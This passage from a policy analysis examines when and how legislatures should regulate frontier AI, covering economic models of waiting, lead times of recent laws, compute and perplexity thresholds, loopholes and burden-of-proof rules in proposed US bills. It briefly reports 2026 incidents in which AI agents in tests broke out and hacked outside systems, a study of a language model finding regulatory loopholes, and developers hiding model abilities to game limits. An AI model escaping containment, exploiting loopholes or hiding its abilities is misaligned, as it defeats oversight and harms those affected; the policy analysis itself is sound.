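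The model assumes the law works perfectly. If the law would prevent only half the harm, the break-even value of r falls from 0.81 to about 0.61, and if it would prevent only a fifth, acting now is never better than waiting. If an unnecessary law goes unrepealed for so long that acting early costs 30 instead of 10, the break-even value falls to about 0.40.

Legislators might also write a better law once they have the evidence. Suppose a law passed today would prevent half the harm, one passed later would prevent 90%, and r is 0.5. Acting now costs 35 (10 for the law and 25 for the harm it fails to prevent), while waiting costs 27.75. But if legislators can improve the early law at no extra cost when the evidence arrives, acting now costs 25. The better choice in this example depends on whether they can amend the law, which supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to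 correct.

Finally, the model treats r as fixed, although a law can change how much people learn. A law that keeps AI models out of use might prevent the small failures that would have revealed a larger problem, while required testing might reveal the problem sooner.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied the closely related question of how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage increases with how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't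 be one.

In this model it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what each industry produces with it. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%.

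Faster improvement in AI makes a disaster worse. It also means that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's benefits, because more of them lie far in the future.

Learning is very slow in this example. By their formula, one year without a disaster lowers the 20% only to about 19%, and 20 years lower it to about 8%. If AI risk were like this, a legislator who waited two or three years for reassurance would get very little.

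Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the inputs are highly uncertain, so the 40 years should not be taken literally. They find that when the possible damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt faster, and they note that faster adoption can also be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

They recommend delaying the use of the technology, not the passage of laws. In their model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. One of their remedies is to keep it out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk is low enough, while letting other industries use it. That would require a legislature to act early and relax the rules later.

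Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. He calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people learn by doing, so wider use makes them more likely to discover a hidden harm.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2, so a cautious government would refuse. But if one period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and people can then stop using it, they would continue only if it is harmless, which gives a 70% chance of a further benefit of 1. Ignoring discounting, the total expected value is −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so it is worth accepting a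 small expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

If people can't stop using AI once they start, the argument is much weaker. Gans finds that a government that was optimistic about AI should then be more cautious than it would be if it had nothing to learn. A pessimistic government, which would otherwise allow no use, may still want to allow a little to learn from it.

So the two models differ mainly in where evidence comes from. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when the thing being tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a test before release won't show how a chatbot changes the way millions of students study. For harms like this, he has a strong case for letting people use the technology and watching closely.

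Gans's argument for early use is much weaker for catastrophic risks, and he says he is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as misinformation and job losses. Learning through use whether a model can help someone start a pandemic would mean waiting for someone to try. His argument also requires that the model can be withdrawn, so it applies better to models that run on a developer's own servers than to models whose weights have been published.

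Much of the worrying evidence in 2026 came from tests, including the July incidents at AISI and Hugging Face. This suggests that testing can reveal a good deal about dangerous behavior before release, although both tests had effects outside the laboratory. Gans thinks policy could fruitfully aim to make lab learning more precise, because it may be the cheapest way to learn. A law that requires testing does this, and it would raise r in the waiting model.

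Gans also considers spending money, for instance on cybersecurity, to limit the damage. In the waiting model, if such spending cut H from 1,000 to below 200, waiting would be the better choice for any value of r.

### How long recent laws have taken

The value of r depends heavily on the lead time, and recent laws give some idea of how long that is.

| Law | Counted from | Counted to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
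| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | SB 1047 introduced, February 7, 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 1, 2026 | About 23 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 21, 2021 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models, August 2, 2026 | About 63 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Passed by the legislature, June 2025 | In force, January 1, 2027 | More than 18 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed by the legislature, May 2026 | Annual audits begin, 2028 | At least 19 months |
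| US, draft SAFE AI Act | Enactment | Most measures in effect | 18 months |

The last three rows leave out the time a bill takes to pass the legislature. All five rows leave out the time between the first usable evidence and the first bill, so the true lead times are longer.

Suppose that usable evidence is equally likely to appear at any point in the five years before a disaster. A legislature with a lead time of 23 months would then have about a 62% chance of acting in time. With the earlier numbers, waiting would cost about 19, nearly twice as much as acting now. Waiting would cost less only if the lead time were under a year.

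California's 23 months include a failed attempt, SB 1047. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on August 28, after major amendments (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). The legislature took less than seven months to pass it. Newsom's veto then added a year. California laws normally take effect the following January, so the total would have been about 11 months if he had signed the bill.

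New York's governor also took months to act. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act by June 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but Governor Kathy Hochul still had not acted on it in mid-October, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). She signed it at the end of the year, and developers then had another year to prepare.

The EU's 63 months are somewhat misleading, because the Commission wrote its proposal 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled to modify" the act to cover generative models. The new duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market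 access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission gained those powers 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

The EU's experience also gives some support to waiting. If the EU had passed the act within a year of proposing it, the act would have lacked specific rules for the models that now cause the most concern. The EU could have amended it, but only through another round of negotiations.

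Congress can write bills quickly, but floor votes are harder to get. The FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented cyber capabilities. That month is a reasonable starting point for measuring the federal lead time. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19 and a draft about two weeks later. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said Congress had to act "swiftly" but also "get it right" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer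 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Even if the president signed the act in the first week of January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, which would make the lead time 27 months.

Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The sponsors have a practical reason for it, since a new regulator would have to hire staff and write safety standards. The FAA, for comparison, expects to need five years to write its rules for human spaceflight. But parts of a law can take effect at different times. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, and Congress could also require simple duties, such as keeping records and reporting incidents, long before the detailed standards take effect.

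### The pace of AI

AI capabilities can change a great deal in 18 months. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was scoring 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A rule based on the March results would have been badly out of date eight months later.

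AI's role in research has grown quickly as well. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it may be inaccurate, but it shows a large increase in six months, a third of the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

AI models can do a large share of research work without having the best ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%.

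Forecasts of when AI will outperform human professionals differ by more than 20 years. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records about a somewhat lower bar, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median forecaster in 2047.

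Most of the SAFE AI Act could take effect after the systems it is meant to govern already exist, if the AI Futures Project is right. The panel's forecast would leave enough time for a legislature as slow as the EU's to go through its whole process four times before those systems exist. However, the panel answered in April and May, before much of this year's evidence appeared. The AI Futures Project had just shortened its forecast sharply, so that forecast could change again.

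A legislator can weigh the forecasts by how likely she thinks each one is, without deciding which is right. Suppose she thinks there is a one in three chance that progress will be so fast that evidence will always come too late, and that otherwise it will come in time 95% of the time. Her value for r is then about 0.63, below the break-even point of 0.81. She would have to be about 85% confident in the slower forecast before waiting became the better choice. Mild doubt about the fast forecasts is therefore not enough to justify waiting, at least with these costs.

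These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, though, not when it will do harm. A terrorist could misuse a model that is far below expert level at most tasks, and very capable systems could be in use for years without a catastrophe.

### Foreseeing a disaster that has never happened

The model also depends on legislators recognising the evidence when it arrives, which is harder if nothing like the disaster has happened before. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) argues that people can sometimes predict a first disaster well enough to act. Its main example is Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State. In 1980, geologists were fairly confident that it was about to erupt for the first time in over a century, even though, the group says, they "had no statistics about reawakening volcanos".

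Before Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, it had last erupted in 1857, so almost no one alive had seen it happen. But Dwight Crandell and Donal Mullineaux of the US Geological Survey had dated the deposits from its earlier eruptions, and in a 1978 report they warned that it could erupt again, perhaps before the end of the century. Geologists had also seen other dormant volcanoes become active. Legislators have no comparable history to draw on for AI.

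Even with that history, the forecast had large gaps. Earthquakes began in March 1980, and the volcano's north side started bulging about five feet a day. Officials closed the area nearest the summit. But nobody predicted the day of the main eruption, May 18, or the full reach of its sideways blast. Most of the 57 people who died were outside the closed zone.

At other volcanoes, the number of deaths depended heavily on how officials responded to warnings. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years before steam explosions began in April 1991. Scientists mapped the danger, and officials moved tens of thousands of people before the volcano erupted in June. The forecast and evacuation saved thousands of lives. Before Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia in 1985, scientists had drawn a map showing that mudflows could reach the town of Armero. Officials did not evacuate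 the town in time, and about 23,000 people died.

Warnings can also be wrong. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for months because of volcanic unrest at La Soufrière, and no major eruption followed. The simple model of waiting leaves out false alarms. With the earlier numbers, a 20% chance that misleading evidence would prompt legislators to pass an unnecessary law would raise the expected loss from waiting by about 1.9.

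The Center for AI Policy also cites the September 11 attacks, saying the FBI had enough intelligence to see that terrorists were training for attacks with planes. But the right warning is much easier to pick out now than it was before the attacks, when officials had to find it among many threats that came to nothing.

Like the 1978 report on Mount St. Helens, expert warnings about AI describe a danger without giving a date. The incidents of 2026 may be like the earthquakes that came later. But geologists could interpret those earthquakes because they had seen similar ones before other eruptions, and nobody knows which AI incidents, if any, come shortly before a catastrophe.

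Officials near a volcano also need much less warning than legislators do. They had about two months at Mount St. Helens and ten weeks at Pinatubo, which is enough time to evacuate people. A legislature that needs 18 months or more could do little with two months' warning unless an earlier law had given somebody the power to act.

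## How a statute can describe systems that do not yet exist

To give somebody that power in advance, legislators have to define which developers or models their law covers before anyone knows how the most dangerous systems will work. Legislators who write a law with trigger clauses face the same difficulty. Drafters usually pick something measurable that they expect dangerous systems to have in common, and cover every developer or model above a certain level of it. This *coverage threshold* works only as long as the measure remains correlated with danger.

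### Four possible thresholds

| Threshold | Who can measure it | When they can know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with a rough check from whoever supplies the chips | Before training starts, because developers plan for it | Developers learn to get the same capability from less |
| Revenue | Accountants and tax authorities | After the financial year ends | It misses a rich laboratory with nothing to sell |
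| Tested capability | The developer or an independent evaluator | After at least some of the training | Results can be ambiguous or misleadingly low |
| The developer as a whole | Accountants, if the test is spending on AI research | After the financial year ends | It misses a small company with a dangerous model |

Statutes most commonly describe such systems by *training compute*, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. The EU's threshold is 10^25, but crossing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, as Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are strong enough. Caputo still expects officials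 to rely heavily on the threshold, because they have too few resources to evaluate every model.

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) defend a compute threshold as a first filter in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft by California's expert working group. Most of them work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. They argue that compute is fairly well correlated with capability and difficult to disguise, and that developers can usually tell which side of the threshold they are on because training runs differ so much in size. They would add capability tests, which are harder to carry out but closer to the actual risk.

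A law's reach depends on whether a developer or model must meet all of its tests or only one. California's stricter duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either figure. The EU requires a model to meet only one of its tests, so officials can regulate a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. A law that tests capability only in models above a compute threshold can exempt the harmless ones, but it will miss dangerous models below the threshold.

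A revenue threshold exempts small companies from the law, and accountants can check it, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised billions of dollars by the following year without selling a product. A company like that could train a very dangerous model without earning any revenue.

Tested capability is much closer to what legislators care about. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a statute can't use this threshold to determine who must take precautions when training begins. The threshold also gives developers who want to avoid regulation a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities.

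In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes regulating AI companies rather than individual models. Developers now update their models almost weekly, and researchers are working on models that keep learning, so it may become hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Regulating the company would also let the law cover all its models, including those used only internally, and its security and research practices. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later developed this idea of *entity-based regulation* and suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible way to decide which companies to cover.

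Entity-based regulation suits dangers that come from how a company works, such as poor security or AI agents doing research without supervision. It still needs a threshold to determine which companies it covers, and it would miss a small firm that downloaded a powerful open-weight model and removed the safeguards. California's law is partly entity-based, since many of its duties fall on developers, but it identifies those developers by the models they train.

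### How a fixed line drifts

Suppose a model needs 10^26 training operations today to give a novice serious help with a bioweapon, and a legislature sets its threshold at that level. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model with the same ability will need about 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 10^25 after about 2.1 years. Throughout that time, developers could train such models without reaching the threshold.

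Ball puts recent efficiency gains at around 400% a year. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take roughly a year and a half.

This calculation includes only improvements in training. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and neither the US state laws nor the EU law counts the computing power used for that reasoning. If longer reasoning were worth another threefold increase in training compute, the requirement would fall to 10^25 after 1.1 years instead of 2.1.

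*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could lower the computing requirement further. If it cut the requirement by another factor of ten, somebody could immediately build the model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below even the EU's threshold. The EU counts the computing power a developer uses to generate training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the stronger model.

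The figures for reasoning and distillation are only illustrative, and the gains may overlap, but there is some evidence that developers have changed how they improve models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well.

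California's compute threshold may already be missing important models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements in December that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. A commenter points out that the statements cover only most of the Claude models released this year, so the largest ones may have used more.

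If that is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year, but many of its models do not legally count as frontier models. For those models, Anthropic would not have to publish the report that the law requires with each new frontier model.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and Ball worries that the law will eventually cover small firms that can't easily comply. Raising the threshold would address this problem, but lawmakers would need to lower it to account for more efficient training.

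Legislators therefore have to decide whether the number should cover the most advanced developers, in which case they should expect to raise it over time, or every model with a particular dangerous ability, in which case they should expect to lower it. In the example, it would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, and many more organisations could afford to train a model of that size.

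### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, because it would be harder to get around with more efficient training. It applies after *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and before reinforcement learning.

If the model gives each correct next piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2, so lower is better. More generally, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. This average is called the *loss*, or log-perplexity.

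Pachocki suggested that companies commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up. These would be agreements among companies, but a legislature looking for a better threshold could use the same measures.

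OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. A compute threshold would not show how much of the faster fall came from better methods.

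The main problem is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. A limit set in 2023 at about GPT-4's level would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

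Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make things worse, because it has alignment problems of its own.

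A developer would game a limit on perplexity by making its model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick immediately but might miss a subtler one. It might also be unclear whether a developer was cheating at all, for instance if it adopted an unusual way of dividing text into pieces.

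Larsen and colleagues think auditors may need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. They also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. If the limit ended or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, because it would slow development somewhat and companies could improve the standard later.

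Perplexity isn't ready to be the only threshold in a statute. Companies use different data and divide text differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The law would have to specify a common test and who runs it. But a legislature could already require developers to report their figures to an agency, which would help officials see when a compute threshold had stopped working.

### Keeping the definition up to date

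Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They predict that California's legislators will leave it out unless somebody champions it. They see three obstacles: companies dislike unpredictable changes, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the expertise to choose a good number.

They think careful drafting can deal with all three. The law can schedule regular reviews with fixed procedures. It can also name a competent agency and give it the data and staff it needs. A purpose clause can limit future changes so that the law applies, for instance, "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" in some field, or to models that substantially increase a named risk. To avoid burdening developers of older models, the law can let them apply for an exemption after months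 of use without serious problems.

They cite SB 1047 as an example of the omission and write that its final draft adjusted only for inflation. This appears to be a mistake, because the bill the legislature passed required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027. Their prediction fits SB 53 better. Under that law, California's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has to pass another law to adopt them.

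The European Commission can change the EU's threshold on its own unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which is much faster than amending the act. An American legislature could give an agency a similar power, within the limits courts set on such delegation.

An *expiry date* forces the legislature to look at the whole law again, which is useful if the original approach was wrong. But the law can also lapse by accident. In 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal program to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, but one senator's objection prevented quick passage in the Senate, and the program expired that July. A law against catastrophic risk would be safer if only its thresholds expired and an agency replaced them, while the basic duties stayed in force.

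Whoever updates the definition has to know what developers are building. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) recommends a national register of frontier models. Before deploying an advanced model, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, the model's size, the data and computing power used to build it, how the developer has tested it, and what risks the developer knows of. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard to register.

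When Hadfield and two co-authors first proposed the register in 2023, they suggested a threshold just above the largest model then available and expected it to move. They wanted to cover models that officials knew nothing about, so they did not have to guess at what point models become dangerous. The register would also build expertise inside the government. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply and let officials halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

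### Rules, standards and loopholes

A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a *rule*, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a *standard*. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for frontier AI, calling standards "principles". A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Developers know what it requires, and officials can enforce it cheaply, but it can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A principle might require only that frontier systems be safe and secure. It adapts to new technology, but it gives developers less certainty and costs more to enforce.

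Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers comply, and add rules as people learn which safety practices work. Dickinson also prefers broad standards, but he would usually have courts apply them after harm has occurred.

The case for starting with principles depends on developers being better placed than officials to invent safety practices, and on officials finding it easier to judge a practice than to design one. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that outsiders can judge practices, but a new agency might lack METR's expertise and access. If the agency couldn't tell good practices from bad, a principle would leave developers largely free to decide for themselves, and a few crude rules might work better.

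Legislators can also write a precise rule for which companies a law covers and broader standards for what those companies must do. A company needs to know whether the law applies to it, and a numerical threshold helps it tell. Specifying every safeguard in advance is less important.

When a law sets a numerical threshold, people can stay just below it. In 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia then designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. The government tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip that complied with the new rules.

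AI may make loopholes much easier to find. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, by Wei Liu and colleagues, tested a fairly small language model in simulated settings based on past regulations. The model rediscovered about 61% of the known loopholes without being told to look for them. When the researchers patched the rules, it found ways around the new wording.

A simulation doesn't show how often a real company would use such a loophole or whether a court would accept it. The largest developers can already afford excellent lawyers, so the main change for them may be how quickly they find loopholes. If a company can find a new one in a day and a legislature takes 18 months to close it, the law will usually be behind.

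Tax law offers a partial solution, since many countries let courts disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly count two training runs as one if the developer separated them mainly to stay below the threshold. Such a rule would give honest companies less certainty, and the developer could carry on during a dispute that took months. Legislators could also have AI models search a draft for loopholes before they vote on it. This would cost little, but developers may have stronger models than the legislature does.

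### Models used only for research or inside a company

The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that developers place on the market. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption protects scientists from paperwork, but the July breach at Hugging Face began in a test involving an unreleased model.

The research exemption has become a practical problem for the European Commission. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report (December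 2026).

The act's text supports arguments on both sides. It appears to exempt a cybersecurity test of an unreleased model. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers has clearly reached the real world. The companies could reply that the act defines real-world testing as something a developer does deliberately, whereas an escape is an accident. The Commission's position is stronger if the model was already on sale, because the developer then had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

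California deals with internal use more directly. Under SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. These reports should give officials some warning, but they do not let officials stop the developer from using the model.

Hadfield leaves open whether her register should cover models that companies use only internally. Her enforcement method relies partly on customers, and these models have none. Ball's approach avoids this problem because a duty on the company can apply whether or not it sells the model.

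A law that covered all research could burden universities and hinder safety work, which sometimes involves deliberately training a model to misbehave. A high compute threshold would exempt most universities. For the large developers still covered, the legislature could keep duties light while an experiment is properly contained and make them stricter once a model can reach the internet or change the developer's code.

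## What must be proved, and to whom, before a government may stop a model

When a law covers a model, someone must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify stopping it. The *burden of proof* determines whether the government or the developer must persuade the decision-maker, and the *standard of proof* determines how strong the evidence must be.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner shows that when safety is uncertain, whether a plane flies can depend on who has the burden of proof. After one crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another one crashed and killed 157 people. Two days later the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the plane, and the next day it grounded it, citing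 new evidence that linked the crashes. Until then, others had to show that the plane was dangerous. Now Boeing had to satisfy the FAA that it was safe, and the plane stayed on the ground for the 20 months that took.

In most US civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. Some claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The more-likely-than-not standard makes sense when wrongly ruling for either side would be about equally bad. But suppose that wrongly releasing a dangerous model would be 19 times as bad as wrongly stopping a harmless one. Stopping a model would then be worthwhile whenever the chance that it is dangerous was above 5%, because at 5% the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1).

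A legislature also has to say what the evidence must prove. An estimated 5% chance that a model will cause a disaster does not prove that it will, but the estimate may be enough if the law requires proof only of a serious risk and the government can show that the estimate is probably sound.

### The restrictions of June 2026

No federal statute yet sets a burden or standard of proof for stopping a frontier model, but the government has restricted some models anyway. President Trump's June 2 executive order said it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing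 Frontier AI*. Both groups call the result a de facto licensing system.

This approach let officials act quickly, without first waiting for Congress, publishing a safety standard or persuading a judge. But a developer had no clear way of knowing what would satisfy those officials. In August, a group of senators asked the administration which legal authorities it was relying on and which officials made the decisions. In their questions, they listed seven federal bodies that might be involved (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

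*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls the arrangement ad hoc and recommends mandatory vetting before release. An informal power also depends heavily on who holds it. A president could use it against a company he disliked, or never use it because he thought the danger was a hoax. And a company can refuse a request, though it may fear the consequences.

### Four proposals compared

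Three federal bills would replace this with a written procedure: the SAFE AI Act draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal to legislators, and Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. (The kill switch bill is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, Roll Call reports.)

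The FRONTIER column below follows the bill introduced in July, which has the most detailed procedure. Trahan's revision may change some of it.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
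| Who sets the standard | The government | A new Commerce regulator | Congress sets a general test, which verifiers apply | Congress, with no power for Commerce to add standards |
| What must be shown | That the model meets the standards, or, for an emergency order, that it is a serious and immediate danger | Enough for the regulator to approve release | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
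| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce regulator | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge |
| What a court may review | The agency's decision, under general administrative law unless the act says otherwise | The same | The order, after an agency hearing | Every question, without deference |
| While the question is open | The model waits for testing | The model stays unreleased | The model stays available until the Secretary acts, and an order normally stays in force during a challenge | The model stays available unless the judge orders otherwise |

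MONITOR puts the burden of proof most clearly on the developer, because nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. SAFE also expects the developer to satisfy the government before release. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. But for an emergency order, officials would presumably have to justify calling a model a serious and immediate danger.

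The rule for undecided cases can matter more than the official standard. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress reversed the default and barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it. MONITOR would set the same default for AI models. But a slow or understaffed regulator would then hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones.

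Many safety groups want the government to set the standards. In a letter published by ARI (2026), twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders in September for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. SAFE comes closest to what they asked for. Even the revised FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

### How a FRONTIER order would work

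The July bill had six sponsors, three from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

This test could allow a very dangerous model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the verifier expected $10 billion in benefits, its precautions would pass. That may be a fair trade for society as a whole, but the people who die in a disaster may not be the ones who benefit. Verifiers would also have to estimate benefits, which safety testing doesn't measure.

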